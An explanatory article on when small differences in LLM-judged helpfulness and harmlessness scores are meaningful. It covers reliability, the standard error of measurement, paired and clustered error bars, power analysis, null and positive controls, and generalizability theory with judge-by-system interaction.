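# When small shifts in LLM-judged helpfulness and harmlessness scores mean anything

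## What a judged score is and how measurement error is expressed

Developers of language models often have to grade responses that have no answer key, such as advice, summaries or refusals. Paying people to read thousands of them is slow, so developers commonly use another large language model (LLM) as the grader, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The grading model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score or a preference. Developers often use it to grade helpfulness, meaning how well a response does what the user wanted, and harmlessness, meaning how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. An assistant that refuses more requests will tend to score higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness, so developers look at both scores together.

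Suppose a developer retrains an assistant and gives the old and new versions the same 400 prompts. A judge scores every response from 0 to 5, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Average helpfulness falls from 4.1 to 4.0, and average harmlessness rises from 4.3 to 4.4. The developer could easily conclude that retraining made the assistant slightly safer at the expense of a little helpfulness. People do settle real comparisons on margins like these. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives the example of a method that counts as better because it scores 7.4 rather than 7.2 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of judged test questions.

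If the developer repeated the whole evaluation without changing anything, the average scores would still differ a little. Psychologists and doctors have long had the same problem with exams and symptom questionnaires, and they have standard ways to express this variation. Most of these methods also apply to LLM judges, with some pitfalls.

### Judges, systems and items

A *judge* is a language model together with its prompt and settings. The definition includes the prompt and settings because changing either can change the scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) formalises a single judging trial as a random mapping from inputs to a verdict. The inputs are the question, the candidate responses, the wording of the judge's instructions, and settings such as the choice of model, the order of the responses and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Because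 the mapping is random, identical inputs can produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

A *system* is the model or model version being evaluated, so the example has two systems. An *item* is one test prompt and the response or responses to it. The example has 400 items.

An LLM judge can give one response a number on its own, called a *pointwise score*, like the 0–5 scores above. It can also pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which is called a *pairwise judgment*. Pairwise judgments produce a win rate rather than an average score, so "helpfulness fell by 0.1" is a claim about pointwise scores, and the arithmetic below applies only to them.

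### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest body of theory about exam scores, starts from one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

The observed score X is the sum of the true score T and the error E. *Quantifying Test-Retest Reliability Using the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient and the SEM* (Weir, 2005) describes the true score as the mean of an infinite number of scores from the same subject. If the same judge scored the same response thousands of times and the scores averaged 3.8, a score of 4 today would have an error of +0.2.

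The "true" score T can therefore still be wrong, because repeating a measurement exposes only the errors that differ between repeats. If a judge always scores long answers half a point too high, it will do so in every one of those thousands of runs, and T will include the excess. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong.

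E and, strictly, T also depend on what the developer repeats. Scoring the same text again shows how much the judge's own scores vary. Getting a new response to the same prompt adds variation in the assistant's responses, and switching judges adds disagreement between judges. When a report quotes "the measurement error" of a judged score, readers most need to know which of these varied.

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

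$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The ratio runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a version of it to judges and describes a value of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error.

T cannot be observed, so reliability has to be estimated, usually with the *intraclass correlation*. The evaluator scores each response k times, puts the scores in a table with one row per response, and compares the spread between rows with the spread within them. The simplest form is (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW), where MSB is the mean square between responses and MSW is the mean square within them. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare this with two other single-score versions,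 which allow for a column of the table that runs high or low throughout. The absolute-agreement version counts such a shift as error, while the consistency version ignores it. In one of Weir's teaching examples, eight people lift about 16 kg more on the second day than on the first, yet the consistency version is still 0.998, against 0.90 for absolute agreement. If the columns are judges, a column that runs low is a severe judge. That severity cancels in the difference when one judge scores both versions of an assistant, but it biases a comparison between last year's score from one judge and this year's from another. Liljequist and colleagues advise computing all three versions and treating a gap between them as a sign of bias.

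Reliability rises when the responses differ more from one another, even if the judge is no better, because real differences between the responses are in the numerator of the ratio. Weir shows this with two invented sets of squat lifts in which the eight lifters' day-to-day changes are identical. The intraclass correlation is 0.95 in the set where the lifters differ a great deal in strength and 0.55 in the set where they are much alike.

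A language-model judge's reliability coefficient can change with how much the answers differ in quality, even when the judge's error rate stays the same. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-element checklists for which the correct marks were known. A standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no marks was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A coefficient of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the judge marked badly, since a marker that made no errors would score about the same. Zhu also simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

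This weakens the case for one use of the 0.7 threshold. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge* treats a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but Zhu objects that the value depends partly on which samples the judge scored. Zhu seems right, since the same judge could pass on a varied set of responses and fail on a uniform one. Zhu also cautions that when one judge with one prompt produced every score, the data contain no variation between judges, so no coefficient computed from them can show how much the choice of judge mattered.

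Most of the variation among the developer's 800 scores comes from some prompts being harder than others and some responses being plainly bad. Very little comes from which version wrote the response. Anand, who treats the system rather than the response as the thing to measure, found that differences between systems made up only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2, another judged benchmark. A reliability of 0.75 across responses therefore shows that a judge can tell good responses from bad ones, but not that it can tell two similar versions of one assistant apart.

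### From reliability to points on the scale

A ratio between 0 and 1 does not tell the developer what to make of a tenth of a point. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) does, because it is in scale points. It is the standard deviation of the errors, the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. If reliability is the true share of the variance, the error share is 1 − reliability, and taking the square root to get back to points gives:

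$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

SD here is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 SEM of zero. In a leaderboard example from Stanford AIMS Lab, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The SEM is 1.58, so the 95% interval around any one model's score is about 3.2 points either way, and models whose scores differ by less than that may well swap places on a rerun.

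The SEM also depends much less than reliability does on how much the subjects differ from one another. Weir's two groups of lifters, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.55, have the same SEM of 7.6 kg because their results vary equally from day to day. An analysis of British postgraduate medical exams, *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, prefers the SEM for this reason. Everyone who sits the second paper has already passed the first, so the candidates are similar and reliability will look poor however good the exam is. Successive versions of one assistant are also similar, so the reliability of their scores can look poor for much the same reason.

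Many fields also use the abbreviation SEM for the standard error *of the mean*, which is the uncertainty in an average over items. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, distinguishes the two standard errors by the mistake each helps prevent. The standard error of measurement helps prevent mistaking measurement error for a change in one individual, while the standard error of the mean helps prevent mistaking sampling error for a difference between groups. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error of the mean but does not change the standard error of measurement. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and 400 items, the standard error of the mean is 1.2/√400, or 0.06. If the reliability of those scores is 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 0.6, so using one in place of the other gives a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

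Now for changes. When a response scores 4 and its replacement scores 3, both numbers contain error. Two independent errors of the same size combine by adding their variances, so the error in the difference is √2 times the error in either score. The *smallest detectable change* is the change that exceeds this combined error at 95% confidence:

$$\text{smallest detectable change} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM}$$

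Clinical psychologists often use the same quantities to judge whether a patient has really changed during therapy. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) defines a *reliable change index* as the patient's change in score divided by the standard error of the difference, √2 × SEM. A change counts as reliable when the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the paper's example, the scale has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, which gives an SEM of 3.35 and a standard error of the difference of 4.74. A patient who moves from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15/4.74, or 3.16, which is very unlikely to come from measurement error alone.

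### One response, then four hundred

Suppose the developer's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.75. Then:

- SEM = 1.2 × √0.25 = 0.6 points
- smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 0.6 = 1.66 points

So a single response has to lose 1.66 points on a scale of 0 to 5 before the developer can be confident that it got worse. A fall from 4 to 3 has a reliable change index of only 1.18, below the required 1.96. If the judge gives whole numbers, the fall must be at least two points. The 1.66-point threshold is an average over the scale. The normal distribution behind the 1.96 is a rough approximation near the top, where error can lower a very good response's score but hardly raise it.

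Extreme scores need a further correction. If a response scores 2 on a set averaging 4, measurement error probably lowered its score, and the best estimate of its true score is closer to the average. Weir's correction multiplies the score's distance from the mean by the reliability, which gives an estimated true score of about 2.5 here. If a developer collects the worst-scoring responses, retrains the assistant and scores its new answers to the same prompts, the average score should rise somewhat even if the retraining had no effect.

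An average has less measurement error than a single response's score because errors in opposite directions cancel. Clinical studies such as *The Modified painDETECT Questionnaire for Patients with Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis* calculate the smallest detectable change for a group by dividing the smallest detectable change for an individual by the square root of the number of people. With 400 responses, the divisor is 20, so the smallest detectable change falls from 1.66 to 0.08. The 0.1 drop in helpfulness slightly exceeds this threshold.

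That division is valid only if the errors are independent. Averaging reduces errors that vary from response to response, but not an error shared by all of one version's responses. Suppose the new version writes in a drier style, and this judge marks dry writing down slightly. The same small penalty then affects all 400 scores and remains in full in their average.

Even a very small correlation between errors can change the answer. Suppose the errors on one version's responses have a correlation of 0.01 with each other and none with the errors on the other version's. This is equivalent to adding a shared error, typically 0.06 points up or down, to every score for a given version, which no one would notice by reading the scores. The smallest detectable change in the average then rises from 0.08 to about 0.19, so the developer's 0.1 is no longer detectable. Adding prompts would not fix this,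 because even with an unlimited number the threshold would only fall to about 0.17.

The figure of 0.08 is also limited because it covers only errors in scoring these 400 prompts, not variation from the choice of prompts. The old version might have scored higher on a different 400.

A real fall of 0.1 in the average score can come from very different changes in individual responses. Over 400 responses, it totals 40 points. Every response may have become a tenth of a point less helpful, or 20 may have lost two points each, perhaps because the new version now refuses those requests. These outcomes are quite different for users. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked for such patterns by applying the reliable change index to individual benchmark questions, with answers marked right or wrong rather than scored by a judge. Two small open models, Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, each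 answered 2,000 questions ten times. The newer model scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall, but this gain was the net result of two much larger changes that nearly cancelled. Performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably deteriorated on 10.3%.

Counting changed items can mislead, though, because at a 95% threshold about one item in twenty will cross it even when nothing has changed. For the developer, that means about ten apparent improvements and ten apparent deteriorations out of 400 items. Cacioli checked for this by shuffling the version labels many times. In a second pair of models, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the 254 questions that seemed to have deteriorated were no more than the shuffling could produce.

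Cacioli also points out that the clinical index concerns a person with a fairly stable trait who answers a questionnaire of many questions, which is not much like a model answering one benchmark item ten times. The part that carries over is the rule that a change must be larger than imprecision alone could make it.

### Three questions about a tenth of a point

The developer's 0.1 raises three questions, and a yes to one of them does not imply a yes to the others.

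Does the shift exceed noise? This is the question that the 0.08 answers, given independent errors and a fixed set of prompts.

A shift in scores from one judge may not appear with another. Judges can differ widely in how severely they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, several models marked the same 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 below. If a judge is equally severe on both versions, its severity cancels in the developer's comparison. But judges can also disagree about which version is better, and that disagreement doesn't cancel and can't be measured with a single judge.

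Jacobson and Truax imagine an obesity treatment after which patients lose two pounds on average while an untreated group loses nothing. If weight loss varies little between patients, the statistical effect may be large even though the benefit is trivial. Similarly, a developer with enough prompts could reliably detect a fall in helpfulness too small for any user to notice.

People who work on evaluation weigh these questions differently, which leads to three views of what makes a small shift believable. On the first, an error bar on the average is enough, provided it reflects the spread across prompts and any grouping among them. On the second, the error bar must also include error from the judge, because errors from a shared judge are not independent and adding prompts will not remove them. These two views differ on the assumption behind the 0.08. On the third, which comes from medicine,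 a shift should be compared with a threshold that cannot be found by improving the error bar. This threshold is the minimal important difference, the smallest difference that would matter to the people affected.

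## The case for an error bar on the average score

Developers choose between versions of an assistant by their average scores, and much of the error in single scores cancels in an average. Some people therefore want an error bar on each difference in averages, to show how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with new prompts and responses. If the error bar is too wide, evaluators usually add more prompts.

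*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the n prompts as a random sample from a very large pool of similar ones and estimates the average score over the whole pool. The uncertainty in that estimate is the standard error of the mean, SE = SD/√n. For the developer this was 0.06, so the 95% interval around an average of 4.0 is about ±0.12. The standard deviation is calculated from the judge's scores, so it already includes the judge's random error, chance variation in the assistant's responses, and differences in difficulty between prompts. The developer doesn't have to measure any of these separately.

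The right standard error depends on which prompts the average is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST released in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. SD/√n is a valid standard error for the wider population, but it is too large for the benchmark's own questions because it includes random variation in which questions were drawn. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population. The developer's users will send prompts that are not among the 400, so the claim about the wider population is normally the relevant one.

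### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

If the two versions had answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be √(0.06² + 0.06²), or about 0.085. The difference would have to reach about 0.17 to be significant at the 95% level, so a fall of 0.1 could easily be noise.

But both versions answered the same 400 prompts. When a prompt is hard and both versions lose a point on it, both averages fall and the difference between them stays the same. Miller's advice is to subtract the scores prompt by prompt and treat the 400 differences as the data. If $d_i$ is the difference on prompt i and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, then:

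$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' scores across prompts. The last term is the gain from pairing, and it grows as the versions agree more about which prompts are hard. With r = 0.5 the variance of the difference halves. (Miller's worked example gives the saving at that correlation as a third, which is a slip: a third corresponds to r = 1/3.)

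With r = 0.5, the developer's standard error is 0.06. The *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest difference between two averages that exceeds noise at 95% confidence, is then 1.96 × 0.06, or 0.12. The observed difference of 0.1 is smaller than this, and would be detectable only if r were above about 0.64. Pairing can help only so much, because random errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated and lower the correlation. If the reliability of the scores is 0.75, r cannot be expected to exceed 0.75. At that value the minimum detectable difference is 0.08, which matches the earlier result from the standard error of measurement. The two calculations agree when exactly the same prompts are hard for both versions, so that only measurement error makes the differences vary.

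Pairing helps most when the two systems are nearly the same model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared models with copies modified to run more efficiently, using questions with right and wrong answers. In a typical case, each version gets about half the questions right, and on about 10% of them one is right and the other wrong. Ignoring the pairing then overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. Their test uses only the questions where one version was right and the other wrong, and checks whether the copy's losses outnumber its gains by more than chance would explain. It could detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy, and it did not flag changes that in theory leave a model's output unaffected.

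Leaderboards usually lose the advantage of a paired comparison because they give each model its own error bar. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 models on tasks from German public administration and calculated an interval for each. On question answering, only 2 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had intervals that did not overlap, and the intervals of 15 models overlapped with the leader's. Without the intervals, the ranking would have shown 39 distinct places. Two intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison would separate the models, so the number of neighbouring pairs that can be told apart is probably higher than 2.

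### Prompts that come in groups

Dividing by √n is correct only if the prompts are independent. In many test sets they aren't, because several questions are about the same passage or several prompts reword the same scenario. A system that misreads a passage may fail every question about it.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the products of deviations within each group, so that prompts that succeed and fail together count for less. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. For equal groups of m prompts, survey statisticians have a simple approximation:

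$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between scores from the same group. Suppose the developer's 400 prompts are 40 scenarios, each worded ten ways. Even if the differences within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error rises by a factor of 1.38 and the minimum detectable difference goes from 0.12 to 0.16.

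Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates affects the variability of a model's score by drawing many sets of 100 maths problems from a large collection. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide with ten templates as with 100, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

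A clustered calculation needs many groups. With ten templates, resampling whole templates raised the coverage to only 85%, and when Qiu took 40 coding tasks from a single software repository, the same method gave intervals that never contained the true score. Qiu brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy by estimating ρ from earlier evaluations and widening the ordinary interval to match. These results are for the scores of single models. Differences between two versions of one assistant may cluster less, since both may misread the same scenario, but a developer would have to check this.

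Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals of this kind are usually much too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred items. The 1.96 depends on the average being roughly normally distributed, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. Harmlessness scores seem especially prone to this problem, since a few very bad responses among hundreds of perfect ones can account for most of the variation.

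### Sampling again, and planning the number of prompts

More prompts reduce every random source of error, but a developer who can't get more prompts can collect several responses to each. Miller divides the variance of an average into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here x is a prompt's expected score, σ² is the variance between repeated scores on one prompt, and K is the number of responses per prompt. Adding responses per prompt shrinks only the term that contains σ². If answers are either right or wrong and the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two responses per question instead of one cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

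Miller advises against removing σ² by lowering the temperature until the assistant gives nearly the same response every time. The developer would be testing a different behaviour from the one users get, and the variance between questions can increase. In one of Miller's examples, a model at temperature zero always gets a true-or-false question right if it answers it correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature, and always gets it wrong if it answers it correctly 40% of the time. The variance between questions triples, and resampling can't reduce it.

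How much repetition helps depends on whether scores vary more between repeated answers or between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers is usually larger once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of typical models can detect is 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this to 8, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the calculations ignore clustering, so the gain for judged helpfulness could be different.

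A developer can also work backwards from the difference of interest to the number of prompts. A real difference exactly equal to the minimum detectable difference will be missed about half the time, since noise is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. To detect a real difference δ 80% of the time, the formula is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

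With r = 0.5, the developer's differences have a variance of 1.44, and detecting a fall of 0.1 takes about 1,130 prompts. With 400 prompts, the chance of detecting it is only 38%. Any detected fall would measure at least 0.12, which overstates the real change.

These methods now appear in official guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends using power analysis when choosing a test set and using the same graders and scoring criteria for every model. It also recommends checking the grader for bias and validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, neither of which the formulas above can do.

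### Testing the evaluation on differences known in advance

The formulas rest on assumptions, which an evaluator can test by measuring something with a known answer. Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, is the best worked example of this with an LLM judge. Kaplan studied whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its responses worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every response from 1 to 7 without being told which technique had produced it. The 220 prompts covered English and Chinese explanations, short programs, arithmetic, and harder problems in maths and programming.

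Each technique produced one response per prompt, while the unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced two. A technique's score on a prompt was the rating of its response minus the average rating of the unmodified model's two responses. A pilot used only one response from the unmodified model, so an unusually poor one made every technique look good on that prompt, and 49% of the variance in the scores was common to all the techniques. With two responses, this share fell to 12%.

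The second response also provided a *null comparison*, a comparison of two samples with no true difference. Both came from the same model with the same settings, so any difference between their averages had to be noise.

Kaplan built another null comparison from speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts the next few words and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the strict acceptance rule, any given text is as likely as if the full model had written it alone, apart from rounding error. The average difference should again be zero, but this time only if the software works. During development, this comparison exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

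An evaluation that never found any difference would also pass both null comparisons. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found something close to this when they told judges to apply a strict standard before preferring either response. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, never preferred either copy in 102 pairs of identical responses. But when one response was better, it chose that one only 59% of the time.

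A *positive control* guards against this by including a difference known to be real. Kaplan used two versions of early exit, a shortcut that skips the later layers of the network. In earlier runs, the two versions had lowered scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points, and Kaplan recorded those figures as predictions.

| Comparison | Expected | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two samples of the unmodified model | 0 | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.08 |
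| Qwen, strict speculative decoding | 0 | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Qwen, early exit with periodic correction | −0.59 | −1.07 | −1.26 to −0.87 |
| Qwen, early exit without correction | −1.05 | −1.67 | −1.90 to −1.43 |
| Llama, two samples of the unmodified model | 0 | +0.09 | −0.06 to +0.25 |
| Llama, strict speculative decoding | 0 | −0.14 | −0.27 to −0.01 |

On Qwen, both null comparisons gave intervals that include zero, and the judge's ratings put the two positive controls in the right order, but the sizes of the effects were far off. Kaplan attributes this to harder problems and to sampling responses differently than in the earlier runs. The controls show that this judge detects a one-point loss, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accurately measure a loss of a tenth of a point.

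The null comparisons also give the noise estimate needed to choose the number of prompts. Scores against the two-response average had a standard deviation of 0.84, so 220 prompts give a 95% interval of 1.96 × 0.84/√220, or ±0.11. An interval of ±0.2 would take about 70 prompts, and ±0.05 about 1,100. With ±0.11, Kaplan could report that storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 changed quality by +0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.12 that fell within the ±0.3 margin fixed beforehand. Storing them in 3 bits lowered quality by 0.70 points.

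Kaplan's data also suggest that a better judge would add little precision. The judge rated 20% of the responses twice, and the two ratings matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point. This implies that the judge's error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.26. Ratings varied much more between responses from the same model to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Kaplan attributes 8% of the variance in a paired score to the judge.

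The 8% looks too low. Each paired score contains three ratings, one of the technique's response and two of the unmodified model's, and counting the error in all three gives about 14%. The conclusion still holds because removing all of the judge's random error would narrow the interval only from ±0.11 to about ±0.10. Dalerci and colleagues found similar stability in a different setting. They ran one judge ten times over the same 200 responses, and the 95% intervals for the average were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale of 0 to 1.

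### Errors that more prompts would not remove

When Kaplan repeated the study on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, strict speculative decoding scored 0.14 below the unmodified model, and the interval excluded zero. Without the mathematical guarantee of no difference, a reader would have taken this for a small but real loss of quality.

The deficit could be due to chance. Kaplan ran four such null comparisons across the two models, and the chance that at least one of four 95% intervals excludes zero is nearly one in five. But the deficit was concentrated in the 40 hard problems, where it reached 0.46 and responses were about a third longer than the unmodified model's. This suggests a fault in the software. Kaplan then had the full model draft for itself and got −0.16, but the interval, from −0.56 to +0.24, was too wide to show whether the cause was chance or a fault. If there was a fault, more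 prompts would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value and made the false loss look more certain.

A null comparison can't reveal every fault either. As Kaplan points out, two samples from one model have an expected difference of zero under any judge, however biased. The comparison therefore measures noise cleanly, but it wouldn't expose a judge that marks down dry writing, because both samples are equally dry. Correcting for such errors takes outside information, such as the small set of human labels that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use in *Noisy but Valid* to estimate a judge's error rates.

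Kaplan had other judges rate some of the responses. Claude Opus 5 scored Qwen's responses 0.36 lower on average than the main judge did, a difference that would cancel in a paired comparison if it were the same for every technique. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings averaged only 0.02 higher than the main judge's, but the gap varied by technique. Gemini rated responses from one early-exit version 0.20 higher and those from speculative decoding 0.10 lower. The 0.20 gap exceeds the interval's ±0.11 margin, which applies only to the main judge's scores.

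But these gaps come from just 25 to 31 responses per condition. The two judges gave the same rating 70% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.26 on a gap measured from 25 responses. Kaplan's sample is therefore too small to show whether the judges really disagree about the techniques, or to show that they agree to within a tenth of a point. Having Gemini rate all 220 responses in each condition would have narrowed the margin to about ±0.09.

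## The case for counting the judge as a source of error

Kaplan's interval of ±0.11 applied to one judge's scores. If another judge would have measured different effects, the results depend partly on the choice of judge, and rating more prompts with the same judge would not change that. People who take the second view of small shifts therefore want an error bar that includes variation between judges. They usually calculate it with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963.

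### Splitting a score into its sources

Classical test theory puts everything that disturbs a score into one error term, E. Generalizability theory splits E into sources and estimates how much variance each contributes, so testers can tell whether to add questions, examiners or repeats.

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) analyzes a Californian science exam in which three raters scored every student on five practical tasks, from 0 to 4. Nearly half the variance in single scores came from students doing well on some tasks and badly on others, and another 29% came from differences between students overall. Differences in severity between raters contributed 0.3%, and the raters showed no measurable disagreement about which students were better. Adding raters would therefore barely improve reliability. The reliability of a student's average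 was 0.73 with five tasks and three raters, and would be 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater. Brennan attributes the raters' consistency to clear scoring criteria and good training, and notes that studies from the 1910s found a wide range of grades for the same schoolwork.

To apply this to language models, replace students with systems, tasks with items and raters with judges. Each score is then a sum:

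$$X = \mu + s + i + j + (si) + (sj) + (ij) + (sij) + e$$

- μ is the overall average.
- s is how much better or worse than average the system is, across all items and judges.
- i is how easy the item is.
- j is the judge's severity.
- (si) is the system doing unusually well or badly on this item.
- (sj) is the *system-by-judge interaction*: this judge scores this system higher or lower than the system's quality and the judge's severity would predict.
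- (ij) is the judge being unusually strict on this item, whichever system answers it.
- (sij) is the judge's particular reaction to this system's response to this item.
- e is what changes when the same judge scores the same response again.

Each term has its own variance, written σ² with the matching subscript. To estimate these variances, an evaluator needs a *crossed* design, in which every judge scores every system on every item.

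### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose the same judges score both versions of an assistant on the same prompts. An easy prompt raises both averages and a severe judge lowers both, so neither affects the difference. All other terms without an s, except e, also cancel, which leaves (si), (sj), (sij) and e.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then had the same five models judge all the responses on a scale of 1 to 10. Averaged over the judges, two of the models finished a tenth of a point apart:

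| Judge | Score for GPT-5.2 | Score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 7.96 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 9.06 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 7.91 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.62 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.52 | −0.03 |
| Average | 8.72 | 8.61 | +0.10 |

Gemini scores both models about 1.7 points higher than Qwen does. This leniency cancels when the models are compared, and the differences the two judges measure are only 0.14 apart. The interaction between judge and model doesn't cancel. GPT-5.2 wins by 0.76 when it is the only judge and loses by 0.25 when Llama is. Both differences are well outside the ordinary 95% interval, so two developers who each used one of these judges could report significant results in opposite directions. The average difference of +0.10 also depends on GPT-5.2's scores for itself, and becomes −0.06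 without that judge.

Judges do seem to favour responses from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open models on the same candidates, and found that judges preferred their own family's responses by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. But self-preference probably explains only a small part of the interaction variance. Anand puts its share at 4.8% at most.

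If different judges score the two versions, severity matters again. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark scored by five judges, estimates each judge's leniency and subtracts it. Without this correction, changing judges could shift a model's estimated ability by up to 0.36 units. After it, the bias is at most 0.06. But the correction covers only those five judges, and subtracting one constant per judge does not remove any disagreement between them about particular systems.

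### Why more prompts do not remove the interaction

A system's average over $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats has this error variance:

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}\right)$$

Averaging shrinks an error only when each new observation draws that error afresh. Each new prompt has a new (si), because the system may happen to be good or bad at that prompt. But (sj) changes only with a new judge, because the judge's bias toward the system's style is the same on prompt 400 as on prompt 1. So $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is divided by $n_j$ but not by $n_i$.

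Each system in a comparison has its own errors, so the variance of the difference is twice this, and the minimum detectable difference is:

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every term but one vanishes and the MDD settles at $1.96 \times \sqrt{2\sigma_{sj}^2}$.

The judge that marked down dry writing was an example of this interaction, with a $\sigma_{sj}$ of 0.06. Including the interaction raises the developer's MDD with 400 prompts from 0.12 to 0.20. Even with unlimited prompts, the MDD would not fall below the floor of 0.17 found earlier, but using three judges would lower that floor to just under 0.10. The developer could not detect the problem from their own data, because the penalty is the same in all 400 differences and so does not increase their spread.

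More prompts can even make the ordinary interval less trustworthy. Suppose the developer wants the difference that judges in general would find, but calculates a 95% interval from one judge's scores. That interval would contain the right value 89% of the time with 100 prompts, 74% with 400, and only 49% with 1,600, because more prompts narrow it around the value that this one judge would give.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Three language models each scored 4,676 of these matches using five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations of model and wording as the correct answer. Intervals from a single combination contained that answer reasonably often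 with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

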